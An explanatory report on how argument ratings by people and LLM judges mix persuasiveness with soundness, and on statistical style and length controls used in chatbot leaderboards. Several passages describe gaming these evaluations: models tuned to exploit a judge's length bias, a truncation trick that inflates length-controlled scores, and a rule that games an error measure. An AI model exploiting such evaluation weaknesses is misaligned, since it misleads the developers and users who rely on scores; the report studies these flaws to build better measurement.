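# Controlling for Style and Hiding the Source When Rating Arguments

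## Persuasive arguments, sound arguments and what a rating measures

Teachers rate arguments when they mark essays, and researchers pay crowd workers to compare posts from debate websites. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now rate arguments too. An LLM used to score or compare texts is called an LLM judge. Developers routinely use such ratings to rank their models and train new ones. But a reader can prefer an argument because it is long, fluent, confident or neatly formatted. These features, together with tone, make up an argument's presentation, or style, as distinct from the claims and reasons in it.

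Researchers correct for presentation in several ways. Some estimate how much length and formatting affect the scores and subtract that effect. Others rewrite every argument in the same plain prose before anyone rates it, or hide from the raters who or what wrote it. Researchers disagree about which correction is right, and partly about whether raters are wrong to prefer well-presented arguments. Resolving these disagreements requires clear terms and a way to count mistakes.

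### Soundness, cogency and persuasiveness

A deductive argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The entry adds that an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Finding a flaw in an argument therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

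Most everyday arguments are looser than this. Their premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and the usual standard for them is cogency. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys the theories and defines an argument as cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for drawing it. "Acceptable" means rationally worthy of belief. The definition uses it instead of "true" because it is often unclear whether a premise is true.

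Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves readers towards its conclusion or wins their preference. Ordinary language blurs it with soundness. According to the same survey, theorists of argument have long asked whether a "strong" argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. A rater asked only "which of these is stronger?" may answer either question. A persuasiveness–soundness gap exists when raters prefer the less sound of two arguments.

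### Two arguments about organ donation

Under a system of presumed consent, the law treats every adult as an organ donor unless that person has registered an objection. Here are two invented arguments for it. The first is terse:

> When someone dies without having recorded a wish, the state must follow some default, and any default will go against what some people wanted. If most adults here would want to donate, a donor default goes against fewer people's wishes. If wrongly taking organs and wrongly leaving them are also about equally grave, that is a reason for presumed consent, as long as objecting is easy and everyone knows how. It does not show that any particular person consented.

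The second is longer and a good deal surer of itself:

> Few questions in public ethics have so clear an answer. Every week patients die on waiting lists while organs that would have saved them are buried. Presumed consent ends this waste with complete respect for individual autonomy. When asked plainly, the great majority of people say they would be glad to donate. Their consent already exists, and legislators have only to recognise it. When a surgeon removes the organs of a man who never registered an objection, she is carrying out his will, for he agreed to this gift as surely as if he had signed a card. Critics who complain that the state is seizing bodies have misunderstood the policy, because nobody loses a right by receiving exactly what he chose. Presumed consent protects autonomy and saves lives, and any society that cares about either must adopt it.

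The argument goes wrong halfway through, when it moves from "the great majority say that they would be glad to donate" to "he agreed". Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who never registered would say yes if someone asked them. The other 20 would say no, and the surgeon cannot tell which group the man on the table belongs to. Even the 80 have not agreed to anything, though they would have if asked. Changing the sentence to "he would probably have agreed" fixes the error, but then the claim that nobody loses a right fails, since the surgeon will sometimes act against a person's will. The conclusion about autonomy therefore depends on the false step.

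Both arguments favour the same policy by design, so that a rater can see which is better without taking a side on organ donation. Liking the policy gives a rater no reason to favour either text. The terse argument is also open to dispute, because someone who thinks that taking organs from an unwilling person is far worse than burying the organs of a willing one will reject its second supposition. But that supposition is stated openly, so a reader can see it and reject it.

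### Why moral arguments have no answer key

A rater's preference can be checked against the right result for a sum or a program, but not for an ethical question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines "conceptual" questions as those that have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments. Most of philosophy falls in this class, including ethical questions such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory.

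They avoid the problem by rating arguments rather than conclusions. They claim that arguments are less contentious, particularly for a reader who knows what other arguments have already been made, but admit that this is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is that few big philosophical debates have ever ended, though both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

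One item from the dataset, a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is", makes the thesis look plausible. The argument runs: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three expert raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critic objects that the second premise brings in the "ought", because calling all her beliefs true includes endorsing her moral ones. The same raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They could score both critiques without settling whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". Anthropic's model Opus 4, working as an LLM judge, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

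But agreement among a few people doesn't show that their ratings are correct. One of the researchers rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most have no rating from anyone else. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*. They hold that argument quality has "no unequivocal ground truth" and that several assessments of the same argument may all be valid. They reviewed 103 datasets of rated arguments and found that only 24 included the individual raters' judgments, so there was no way to see who had disagreed with whom in the rest.

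The two positions are closer than they sound. Reasonable raters will always disagree about some premises, such as whether a life is worth more than a wish, but they should be able to agree on whether "most would" entails "he did". Tests of rating methods on moral arguments are therefore best justified when the faults they use are errors of inference.

### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

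The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* traces the division of argumentation theory into logic, rhetoric and dialectic back to ancient times. Logic treats an argument as an attempt to justify a conclusion, rhetoric treats it as an attempt to persuade an audience, and dialectic treats it as a move in an exchange between opponents. Wachsmuth and colleagues based their taxonomy of argument quality on this division. The taxonomy has 15 dimensions, including overall quality, and Romberg's group describes it as the most commonly adopted scheme in the field.

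| Kind of quality | Main dimension | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency: the premises justify the conclusion | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness: the audience comes to share the author's stance | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of language, arrangement |
| Dialectical | Reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the issue | Acceptability to the whole audience, relevance to a resolution, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

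The survey's taxonomy puts clarity and arrangement under rhetoric, alongside emotional appeal. Under this scheme, putting the steps in the right order makes an argument more persuasive but improves its logic only indirectly. Yet the survey also describes clarity as a prerequisite of *logos*, Aristotle's word for persuasion by reasons. Vague wording can also hide a fallacy. The taxonomy therefore doesn't cleanly separate presentation from reasoning, and anyone who wants to remove the effect of presentation has to decide how to treat clarity.

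The long argument about organ donation does well in the rhetorical row but fails on sufficiency in the logical row. It also fails on rebuttal because it dismisses the critics without answering them.

Three experts scored 304 texts from a debate portal on every dimension, using a scale of 1 to 3. Even the two who agreed most reached only moderate agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for cogency and 0.51 for overall quality (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). For emotional appeal, alpha was 0.26. The experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. Cogent arguments may really be more persuasive, or the experts may have judged arguments cogent because they found them persuasive. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, and the survey leaves the analysis of cause and effect to later work.

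### From judgments to scores

The experts in that study gave pointwise ratings, scoring each argument separately. In pairwise rating, the rater sees two arguments and picks the better one. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) summarises the case for pairwise rating, which is that raters find the choice easier and make it more consistently, and that the method doesn't require assuming the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 2 to 3.

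Pairwise votes need a further step before they yield a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive number, its strength, chosen to fit the record of wins and losses. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the model sets

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 2, A should win 60% of the votes. Rankings often express strengths as points on the Elo scale used in chess, where the gap between two competitors is 400 × log₁₀(*a*/*b*), or zero if they split the votes evenly. A 60% win rate means a strength ratio of 1.5, whose base-10 logarithm is about 0.176, so A leads by about 70 points.

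The formula does not account for why people voted as they did, so a 70-point gain from better reasoning looks the same as one from headings and bullet lists, unless the analyst adds terms for such features to the model.

Asking raters for their reasons helps less when one label covers several qualities. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, examined 736 pairs of arguments for which crowd workers had chosen the more convincing text and labelled the reasons. The most common label, present on 536 pairs, was that the chosen text had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning, or was deeper, so a padded argument and a well-reasoned one could both earn it. Another label combined "credible" with "confident".

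In the same study, 102 lay raters repeated the experts' scoring, with ten ratings for each argument. Their pooled scores for overall quality agreed with the experts' at an alpha of 0.43, which is respectable given how far the experts agreed among themselves. When the researchers split the ten ratings into two groups of five, one group's average cogency scores agreed with the experts' at 0.38 and the other's at only 0.05, so five lay raters seem too few to measure reasoning.

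LLM judges are cheaper and more consistent than human raters. Ocampo's team had 12 openly available models compare about 14,000 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics, which crowd workers had already compared. Over three runs, the models changed their answers in fewer than 7.75% of cases, though they may have been repeating the same mistakes. The best model, Llama-70B, agreed moderately with the human choices, at a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Only one crowd worker had judged each pair, however, so we can't tell whether a second human would have agreed more closely with the first.

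### Confounders and mediators

Two terms from statistics explain most of the disagreement over controls. One is a confounder, which distorts a comparison by affecting both what is being compared and the outcome. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. Comparing only children of the same age removes the apparent advantage of big feet, as it should.

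A mediator is something through which a cause has its effect. Suppose a good piano teacher gets her pupils to practise more, and they play better as a result. If we compare only pupils who practise for the same amount of time, she may look no better than her colleagues, even though she is, because holding practice constant removes her contribution.

Length in an argument can reflect style or substance. A developer may have tuned a model to write at length on every topic, whether or not the extra text adds anything, and then the extra votes for long answers distort any comparison of reasoning. But a thorough author also writes more, in order to answer objections, and wins votes by doing so. In the dataset of Cooper's group, the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong. An analyst cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies, and subtracting the effect of length in the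 second case is over-control, because it removes part of the real difference in quality along with the bias.

### A yardstick for the controls

The measure below is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. It uses pairs of arguments in which one is known to be less sound, such as the two on organ donation, and counts how often raters prefer the less sound one.

- E_raw is the error rate when the less sound argument has the better presentation.
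- E_same is the error rate when the two are equal in presentation.
- E_ctrl is the error rate on the E_raw pairs after a control, such as subtracting the effect of length or rewriting both texts.

Suppose E_raw is 45%, E_same 25% and E_ctrl 30%. Presentation then accounts for 45 − 25 = 20 points of error, and the control removes 45 − 30 = 15 of them, or three quarters. A researcher could fairly report that the control works, but it removes only a third of all the errors. Of the remaining 30 points, 5 are still due to presentation and 25 are mistakes that raters make when neither text is more polished, because they miss the false step even in plain prose. Opus 4's verdict on the Aunt Dahlia critique looks like a mistake of this sort, since the critique is two plain sentences.

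The subtraction isolates the effect of polish only if E_same comes from the same arguments, presented with equal polish, or from pairs that are just as hard to judge. Otherwise, the 20-point difference combines the effect of polish with differences in difficulty.

E_ctrl is also easy to game. A rule that always picks the plainer text would get a perfect E_ctrl of 0% on these pairs, because the less sound argument is always the polished one. The same rule would be wrong on every pair where the sounder argument is also better written, so a control must also be tested on those pairs.

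## First view: presentation is a bias that can be measured and subtracted

The simplest correction is to subtract the effect of presentation from scores after the raters have given them. Its proponents developed this approach for ranking chatbots on everyday requests, with no special attention to moral arguments.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies this view to LLM judges. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all of them. A judge, also running on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The designers originally did not correct for length, because people showed similar biases in the data they analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit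 the judge's preference for long answers, in ways that Dubois and colleagues doubt would have worked on people. They therefore set out to estimate how the judge would have voted if both answers had been "the same length".

On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high, and the Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. *Does style matter?* (August 2024), by LMSYS, the team behind the site, takes up this puzzle. It compares a hypothetical model A, which is accurate but terse, with a model B, which is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, nicely formatted answers. It concludes that "Model A is better on substance, and Model B is better on style", and that a single score hides this.

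The two groups differ over what their corrections remove. Dubois and colleagues call length a "spurious" correlate of quality, so they treat the correction as fixing a measurement error. LMSYS granted that how you say something matters to people, and offered the corrected ranking next to the ordinary one so that readers could see both effects.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Both methods rest on the same algebra. Let β_A and β_B be the natural logarithms of the Bradley–Terry strengths *a* and *b*. Dividing the top and bottom of *a* / (*a* + *b*) by *a* gives

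P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number inside the brackets is the log-odds of a win, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. A model that wins 60% of its votes has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405. Log-odds are convenient because separate influences on a vote can be added.

LMSYS added four of them:

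P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here z₁ is the difference in length between the two answers, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and z₂, z₃ and z₄ are the differences in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The γs are style coefficients, which measure how much each difference affects the vote. Fitting the model means finding the βs and γs that together make the recorded votes most probable. The corrected ranking uses only the βs, which is equivalent to predicting the votes for two answers with the same length and formatting.

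The fit can separate a model's strength from the effect of answer length only because the model writes more than its rival on some questions and less on others. If it wins mostly when its answer is longer, the length coefficient rises and its estimated strength falls, but the estimate doesn't change if it wins just as often with the shorter answer.

Suppose the length coefficient is 0.25 log-odds per standard deviation, and a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival while writing answers one standard deviation longer.

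- Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.
- Without the part due to length they are 0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155.
- The logistic function turns 0.155 back into a win rate of about 54%.
- On the Elo scale, where one unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, the lead falls from about 70 to 27.

The control removed 43 points, well over half the lead. It would have removed the same 43 points whether the model had padded its answers or used the extra space to answer an objection.

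### AlpacaEval's three terms

Dubois and colleagues face a slightly different problem, because every model on their leaderboard plays the same opponent. For a model *m*, the baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, they fit

P(*m* beats *b* on *x*) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x]

The first term is the difference between the models themselves. The second is the effect of length, where Δ is how much longer *m*'s answer is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the length coefficient. The third accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, where d_x is the difficulty of instruction *x*. This term is unrelated to style, but including it removes variation that would otherwise make the other estimates less precise.

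Setting Δ to zero removes the length term, since tanh(0) = 0, and the rest of the formula gives a probability for each instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions, times 100.

They estimate the difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Each model therefore gets its own length coefficient, while Arena's formula assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

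In causal terms, they are estimating a direct effect. They assume that a model influences the judge directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length, and they remove the indirect effect. They call length an "undesirable" mediator, so the regression subtracts the advantage a thorough author gains from length along with everyone else's. The method can estimate how much of a win is due to length, but the analyst decides that this part shouldn't count. "The same length" is also ambiguous, because an editor could shorten a long argument by cutting padding or by cutting a reason, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

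### Two ways to measure a difference in length

Raw token counts are a poor measure because twenty extra tokens matter a lot in a short answer and hardly at all in a long one. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the sum:

z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

The difference in length divided by the combined length is 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises the values so that the coefficients for length, lists and other style features are comparable. The long argument for presumed consent in the previous section has about 140 words and the terse one about 80, so the value before normalisation is 60/220, or 0.27.

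AlpacaEval's version, tanh(Δ/s), uses only the difference in length between the two answers, regardless of how long they are. It limits the influence of very large differences, on the assumption that each further stretch of text has less effect than the one before. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76 and one two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. Beyond that, extra length makes almost no difference, because tanh flattens out towards 1.

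Both measures change sign when the answers swap places, so the corrected scores can still be read as win rates. A model gets 50% against itself, and if A beats B 54% of the time, then B beats A 46% of the time. Dividing a win rate by length would usually violate both properties.

### Why the length coefficient needs a restraint

A correction for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's answers down to a few characters, except the ones that are already good and about as long as the baseline's. The model would then lose whenever its answer is short and do well otherwise. A naive fit would attribute all the losses to length, so when the analyst sets the length difference to zero, it would predict that the model would have done very well.

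Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4. The butchered answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7%, which the length control raised to 25.9% when used without any safeguard. To reduce this inflation, they regularised φ, adding a penalty on large coefficients during the fit. The fit then attributes poor performance to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. They report that the penalty had no noticeable effect on honest models.

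They also tested two simpler corrections proposed by others. One averages the win rate on questions where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate on questions where it wrote less. The truncation trick added 40.8 points to the score under this correction, because a few good answers can make up an entire group. The other correction divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The trick added 3.6 points under it, compared with 8.5 under the regression, but it did slightly worse than the regression on the other tests.

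### What the corrections changed in 2024

Dubois and colleagues ran the most direct test, which was to ask the same model for different amounts of text. They told each model to be as concise as possible, told it to answer in as much detail as possible, or gave it no instruction about length. The table shows the win rates they report for these models, which are now old, in per cent before and after length control.

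| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate across prompts from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's hardly varied after it. It helped less with the other two models. The gap between Claude 2.1's concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Both gaps did shrink as a proportion of the score. The researchers summarise the results this way, reporting that the relative spread across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a model told to be brief can leave out things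 the user needed.

The ranking changed too. A 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models that had been trained on preference ratings fell, and Dubois and colleagues think these models had probably exploited the judge's length bias.

On Chatbot Arena, controlling for style dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 (very close to the invented figure above), compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold.

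LMSYS also fit the model with the formatting features but without length, and the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Most of this apparent reward for lists was a reward for length, since long answers tend to have more lists. Similarly, if thorough answers tend to be long, the length coefficient will include some of the reward for thoroughness, because the model has no separate term for it.

### Tone, emojis and waiting time

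More features are easy to add to the formula. In April 2025 Arena published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers. An LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. It was told to ignore the subject and look only at how the chatbot expressed itself.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except the mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy it. Adding the new features to the fit lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. The Llama result fits a public statement from earlier that month, reproduced on the developer Simon Willison's blog (2025),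 in which the Arena team described the experimental version as a model that Meta had customised to win human preference.

The models' rankings changed again, which shows that the four features used in 2024 had missed part of what voters respond to. The longer list surely misses something as well. For example, the long argument about organ donation has no headers, lists, bold text or emojis. Its main stylistic advantage is confidence ("few questions in public ethics have so clear an answer"), which none of these features measures directly. Style control would adjust for its extra 60 words but not for its confident tone.

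Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built its own ranking of models from votes that users cast during ordinary conversations. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry model that controls for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth.

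Loading time seems ideal to subtract because it is no part of the answer, and users preferred answers that took longer to arrive. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but admits that something it didn't measure could explain the preference. Models that reason at length before replying are slower, and on harder questions they beat the same models without the extra reasoning. Subtracting the effect of the wait could therefore also remove some of the benefit of that reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th under this control alone. A good part of that fall may be justified, though, because most Showdown questions are easy and the extra reasoning gave little advantage on them.

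### How stable are the coefficients?

Style control began as an optional view on Arena's leaderboard and has been the default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiment, in October 2026, provides new coefficients from the same formula. Ten AI systems each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the chatbots' answers without seeing which chatbot wrote which. The systems then received the votes, trained their chatbots further, and went through a second round with a separate set of votes.

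| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Huang and colleagues, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. An answer one standard deviation longer gained about 29 Elo points in the first round and 68 in the second. Some of that difference may be chance, since the intervals overlap and each round had only around a thousand votes. But in both rounds, the effect of lists was far larger than on Arena in 2024, where LMSYS called the formatting effects "second order".

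The correction can be large. In the first round, style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten chatbots from 365 points to 208. It lowered a reference model from NVIDIA by 88 points and raised the chatbot with the shortest answers by 91, though that chatbot still ranked last.

Coefficients also vary with the kind of question. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) ran the same fit on votes about answers to questions with images. The length coefficient was 0.27 overall, 0.46 for describing a picture, 0.36 for creative writing, 0.19 for homework problems and 0.17 for identifying objects or people. An analyst who applied the overall figure to picture descriptions would subtract 47 points for length when voters had awarded 80. Length seems to matter most for questions with no single right answer, so its coefficient might also be large for moral arguments.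 This is a guess, because the study had no category for moral questions.

### Does agreement with voters validate the correction?

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence was that length control brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correlation also depended on which models and votes were compared. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared length-controlled AlpacaEval with Arena on 20 leading models and got 0.92, or 0.88 when they used style-controlled votes on harder questions.

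Even a secure correlation of 0.98 would not show that the corrected score tracks soundness. Arena's voters also favor length, as the coefficient of 0.249 shows. If the judge had favored it equally, correcting only the judge should have made the two rankings less alike. The correlation rose, so the judge probably favored length more than the voters did, or developers had learned to exploit its preference. But the voters, with their own biases, are still the standard. If most of them preferred the long argument about organ donation, a judge that also preferred it would be scored as correct, though both had missed the false step. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge part of this, calling Arena a "silver standard" and noting that internet users may go by surface features rather than, say, factual accuracy.

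Li and colleagues compared an LLM judge's ranking with the ranking from Arena's votes on harder questions. The correlation was 0.967 without style control, 0.949 with style control on the votes alone, and 0.986 with it on both the votes and the judge. So the judge and the voters agree slightly more when length and formatting are controlled for on both sides, but they could still share biases that the four features don't capture and overlook the same errors of reasoning.

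Deliberately changing the style and measuring the effect on the score gives better evidence. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score with the LLM judge rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7, so adding detail no longer raised the score. They concluded that nobody could game the corrected scores through length or formatting.

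Their results for formatting are harder to reconcile with simple subtraction, however. When they told the model to use more headers, lists and bold, the judge's uncorrected score barely changed, from 44.5 to 44.9. After style control, the heavily formatted version scored 34.9 and the ordinary one 41.7. The control seems to have taken about seven more points from the formatted version than from the ordinary one, although formatting had raised the score by only 0.4. Perhaps the instruction also made the answers worse and the formatting hid that. If not, this looks like over-control.

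Huang and colleagues also ran their chatbots through 12 benchmarks of ability, most of which have answer keys or automatic tests, so style control can be checked without relying on voters. If it removes bias and leaves ability, the corrected ratings should match the benchmarks better than the raw ones do. In the first round the correlation was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. In the second it was 0.19 without and 0.30 with. With only ten chatbots, a correlation below about 0.65 could be chance, so we can conclude little from the second round, and the first showed no improvement. This is weak evidence against the correction, since a benchmark of mathematics or coding may miss things that voters rightly care about, and the check isn't available for moral arguments.

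LMSYS acknowledged from the start that "our analysis is still observational". Nobody assigned lengths at random, so an unmeasured cause could make some answers both longer and better. LMSYS gave the example of a step-by-step answer to a reasoning question, where the steps lengthen the answer and may also be why it is right. It also wrote that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, and that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Eight months later, its post on tone and emojis still described the analysis as observational.

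## Second view: presentation is part of an argument's quality

On a rival view, readers are often right to be influenced by the length and formatting that style control tries to discount. If the sentences of the terse argument for presumed consent were shuffled, so that the assumption about what most adults want came after the conclusion that depends on it, every claim and reason would still be there. But readers would have to work out the order before they could tell whether the argument works. A rater who prefers the original is not making a mistake, because being easy to check is a merit in an argument.

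Defenders of this view also argue that controlling for length removes some of the quality being measured, because the extra words in a longer argument often give another reason or answer an objection. This argument would hold even if clear writing had no value.

### Support from theory and from chatbot developers

The taxonomy from Wachsmuth's group gives this view a basis in argumentation theory, since it counts clarity and arrangement as parts of an argument's quality. Ocampo and colleagues describe a dataset by Joshi and colleagues (2023) that measures quality by whether someone could use the argument, as it stands, in a speech for or against the motion. By that measure, a muddled argument is poor even if its reasons are good.

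But the same taxonomy counts emotional appeal, and the long argument for presumed consent would score well on that. Anyone who cites the taxonomy to defend counting clarity needs another reason to exclude the appeals that help a bad argument succeed.

Some people who build chatbots also reject the idea that style is superficial. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human ratings, Lambert objects to the reputation of such training as "just style transfer". He argues that style is intertwined with the information itself, and cites *Sapiens* as a retelling that became a bestseller. He also cites the chatbot Starling Beta, which climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena in 2024 after training on preference ratings. Its answers grew longer, but he thinks the extra length helped readers.

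Lambert doesn't reject length correction, though. He thinks that many developers pushed their models towards longer answers to inflate their scores, and that the corrections in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval let useful models with shorter answers win. He also grants that a long answer can merely feel thorough to someone who reads it quickly. In *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he says style is closely tied to how users receive information but warns that Arena's raw ranking can't show which models solve the hardest problems.

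There is some experimental evidence that visible structure helps readers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, headings, typographical emphasis and similar cues improved what people remembered and could apply, and reduced the mental effort they reported. But the participants were learning from teaching material, and nobody was trying to persuade them. Emphasis helps a reader check an argument only if the author puts it on the steps that matter. For example, bold type on "complete respect for individual autonomy" would draw attention away from the faulty step in the long argument.

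### How subtracting length subtracts reasons

Suppose that Vera and Tom each write an argument on the same 150 questions, and one voter per question picks the better text. Every reason they give is good and takes exactly 50 words. The voters care only about the number of reasons, and each extra reason doubles the odds of winning. Vera is the more thorough author and usually finds more reasons than Tom. The votes come out like this:

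| Vera's extra reasons | Vera's extra words | Votes | Vera's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −50 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 100 | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| All questions | | 150 | 96 | 64% |

Vera wins 96 votes to Tom's 54, a ratio of 1.78, which puts her 100 points ahead on the Elo scale. She deserves the lead because the voters reward only good reasons.

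An analyst who has the votes and the word counts, but no count of reasons, now applies length control:

P(Vera beats Tom) = logistic(*L* + γ*w*)

Here *L* is Vera's lead in log-odds, *w* is the number of extra words she wrote, in units of 50, and γ is the length coefficient. The fit works as follows:

- Where the texts are equally long, *w* = 0 and Vera wins half the votes, which requires logistic(*L*) = 0.5 and therefore *L* = 0.
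- Where she writes 50 words more, she wins two thirds of the votes. The odds are 2 to 1, so γ = ln 2, or 0.693.
- Where she writes 100 words more, the formula gives logistic(1.386) = 80%, and where she writes 50 fewer it gives 33%. Both match the table.

These values reproduce every row exactly, so no other values could make the votes more probable. The correction reduces Vera's 100-point lead to zero, and the analyst reports that she and Tom are equally good once length is taken into account.

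The arithmetic is correct, but the formula adjusts for the number of words without accounting for the reasons given. If Vera had instead padded the same reasons as Tom's for voters who simply like length, the word counts and votes could have been the same, and a corrected lead of zero would have been right.

Adding a count of reasons to the formula wouldn't help with the original data, because the number of reasons and the number of words are perfectly correlated. The fit could assign the 0.693 entirely to words, entirely to reasons, or to any mixture of the two. The analyst would need some texts that break this correlation, such as a 100-word argument with a single reason. For moral arguments, someone would also have to decide which reasons are good, and the ratings were meant to supply that judgment.

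Vera's thoroughness affects the votes through her reasons, so the reasons are a mediator. They also cause her word count, which isn't a mediator because the voters ignore it. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that controlling for something a mediator causes partly controls for the mediator itself. In the example the control is total, because every reason takes exactly 50 words. If reasons ran anywhere from 30 to 70 words, word count would be a less exact measure of how many reasons she gave, and Vera would keep part of her lead.

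Their warning applies to anyone who wants the total effect of the author on the votes. Dubois and colleagues chose to leave out the part of that effect due to length, and they list as a limitation their assumption that people want to compare two models as if their answers were equally long. So the disagreement is about what a score should measure. LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers might actually be better, and Arena later acknowledged the same about answers with a positive tone.

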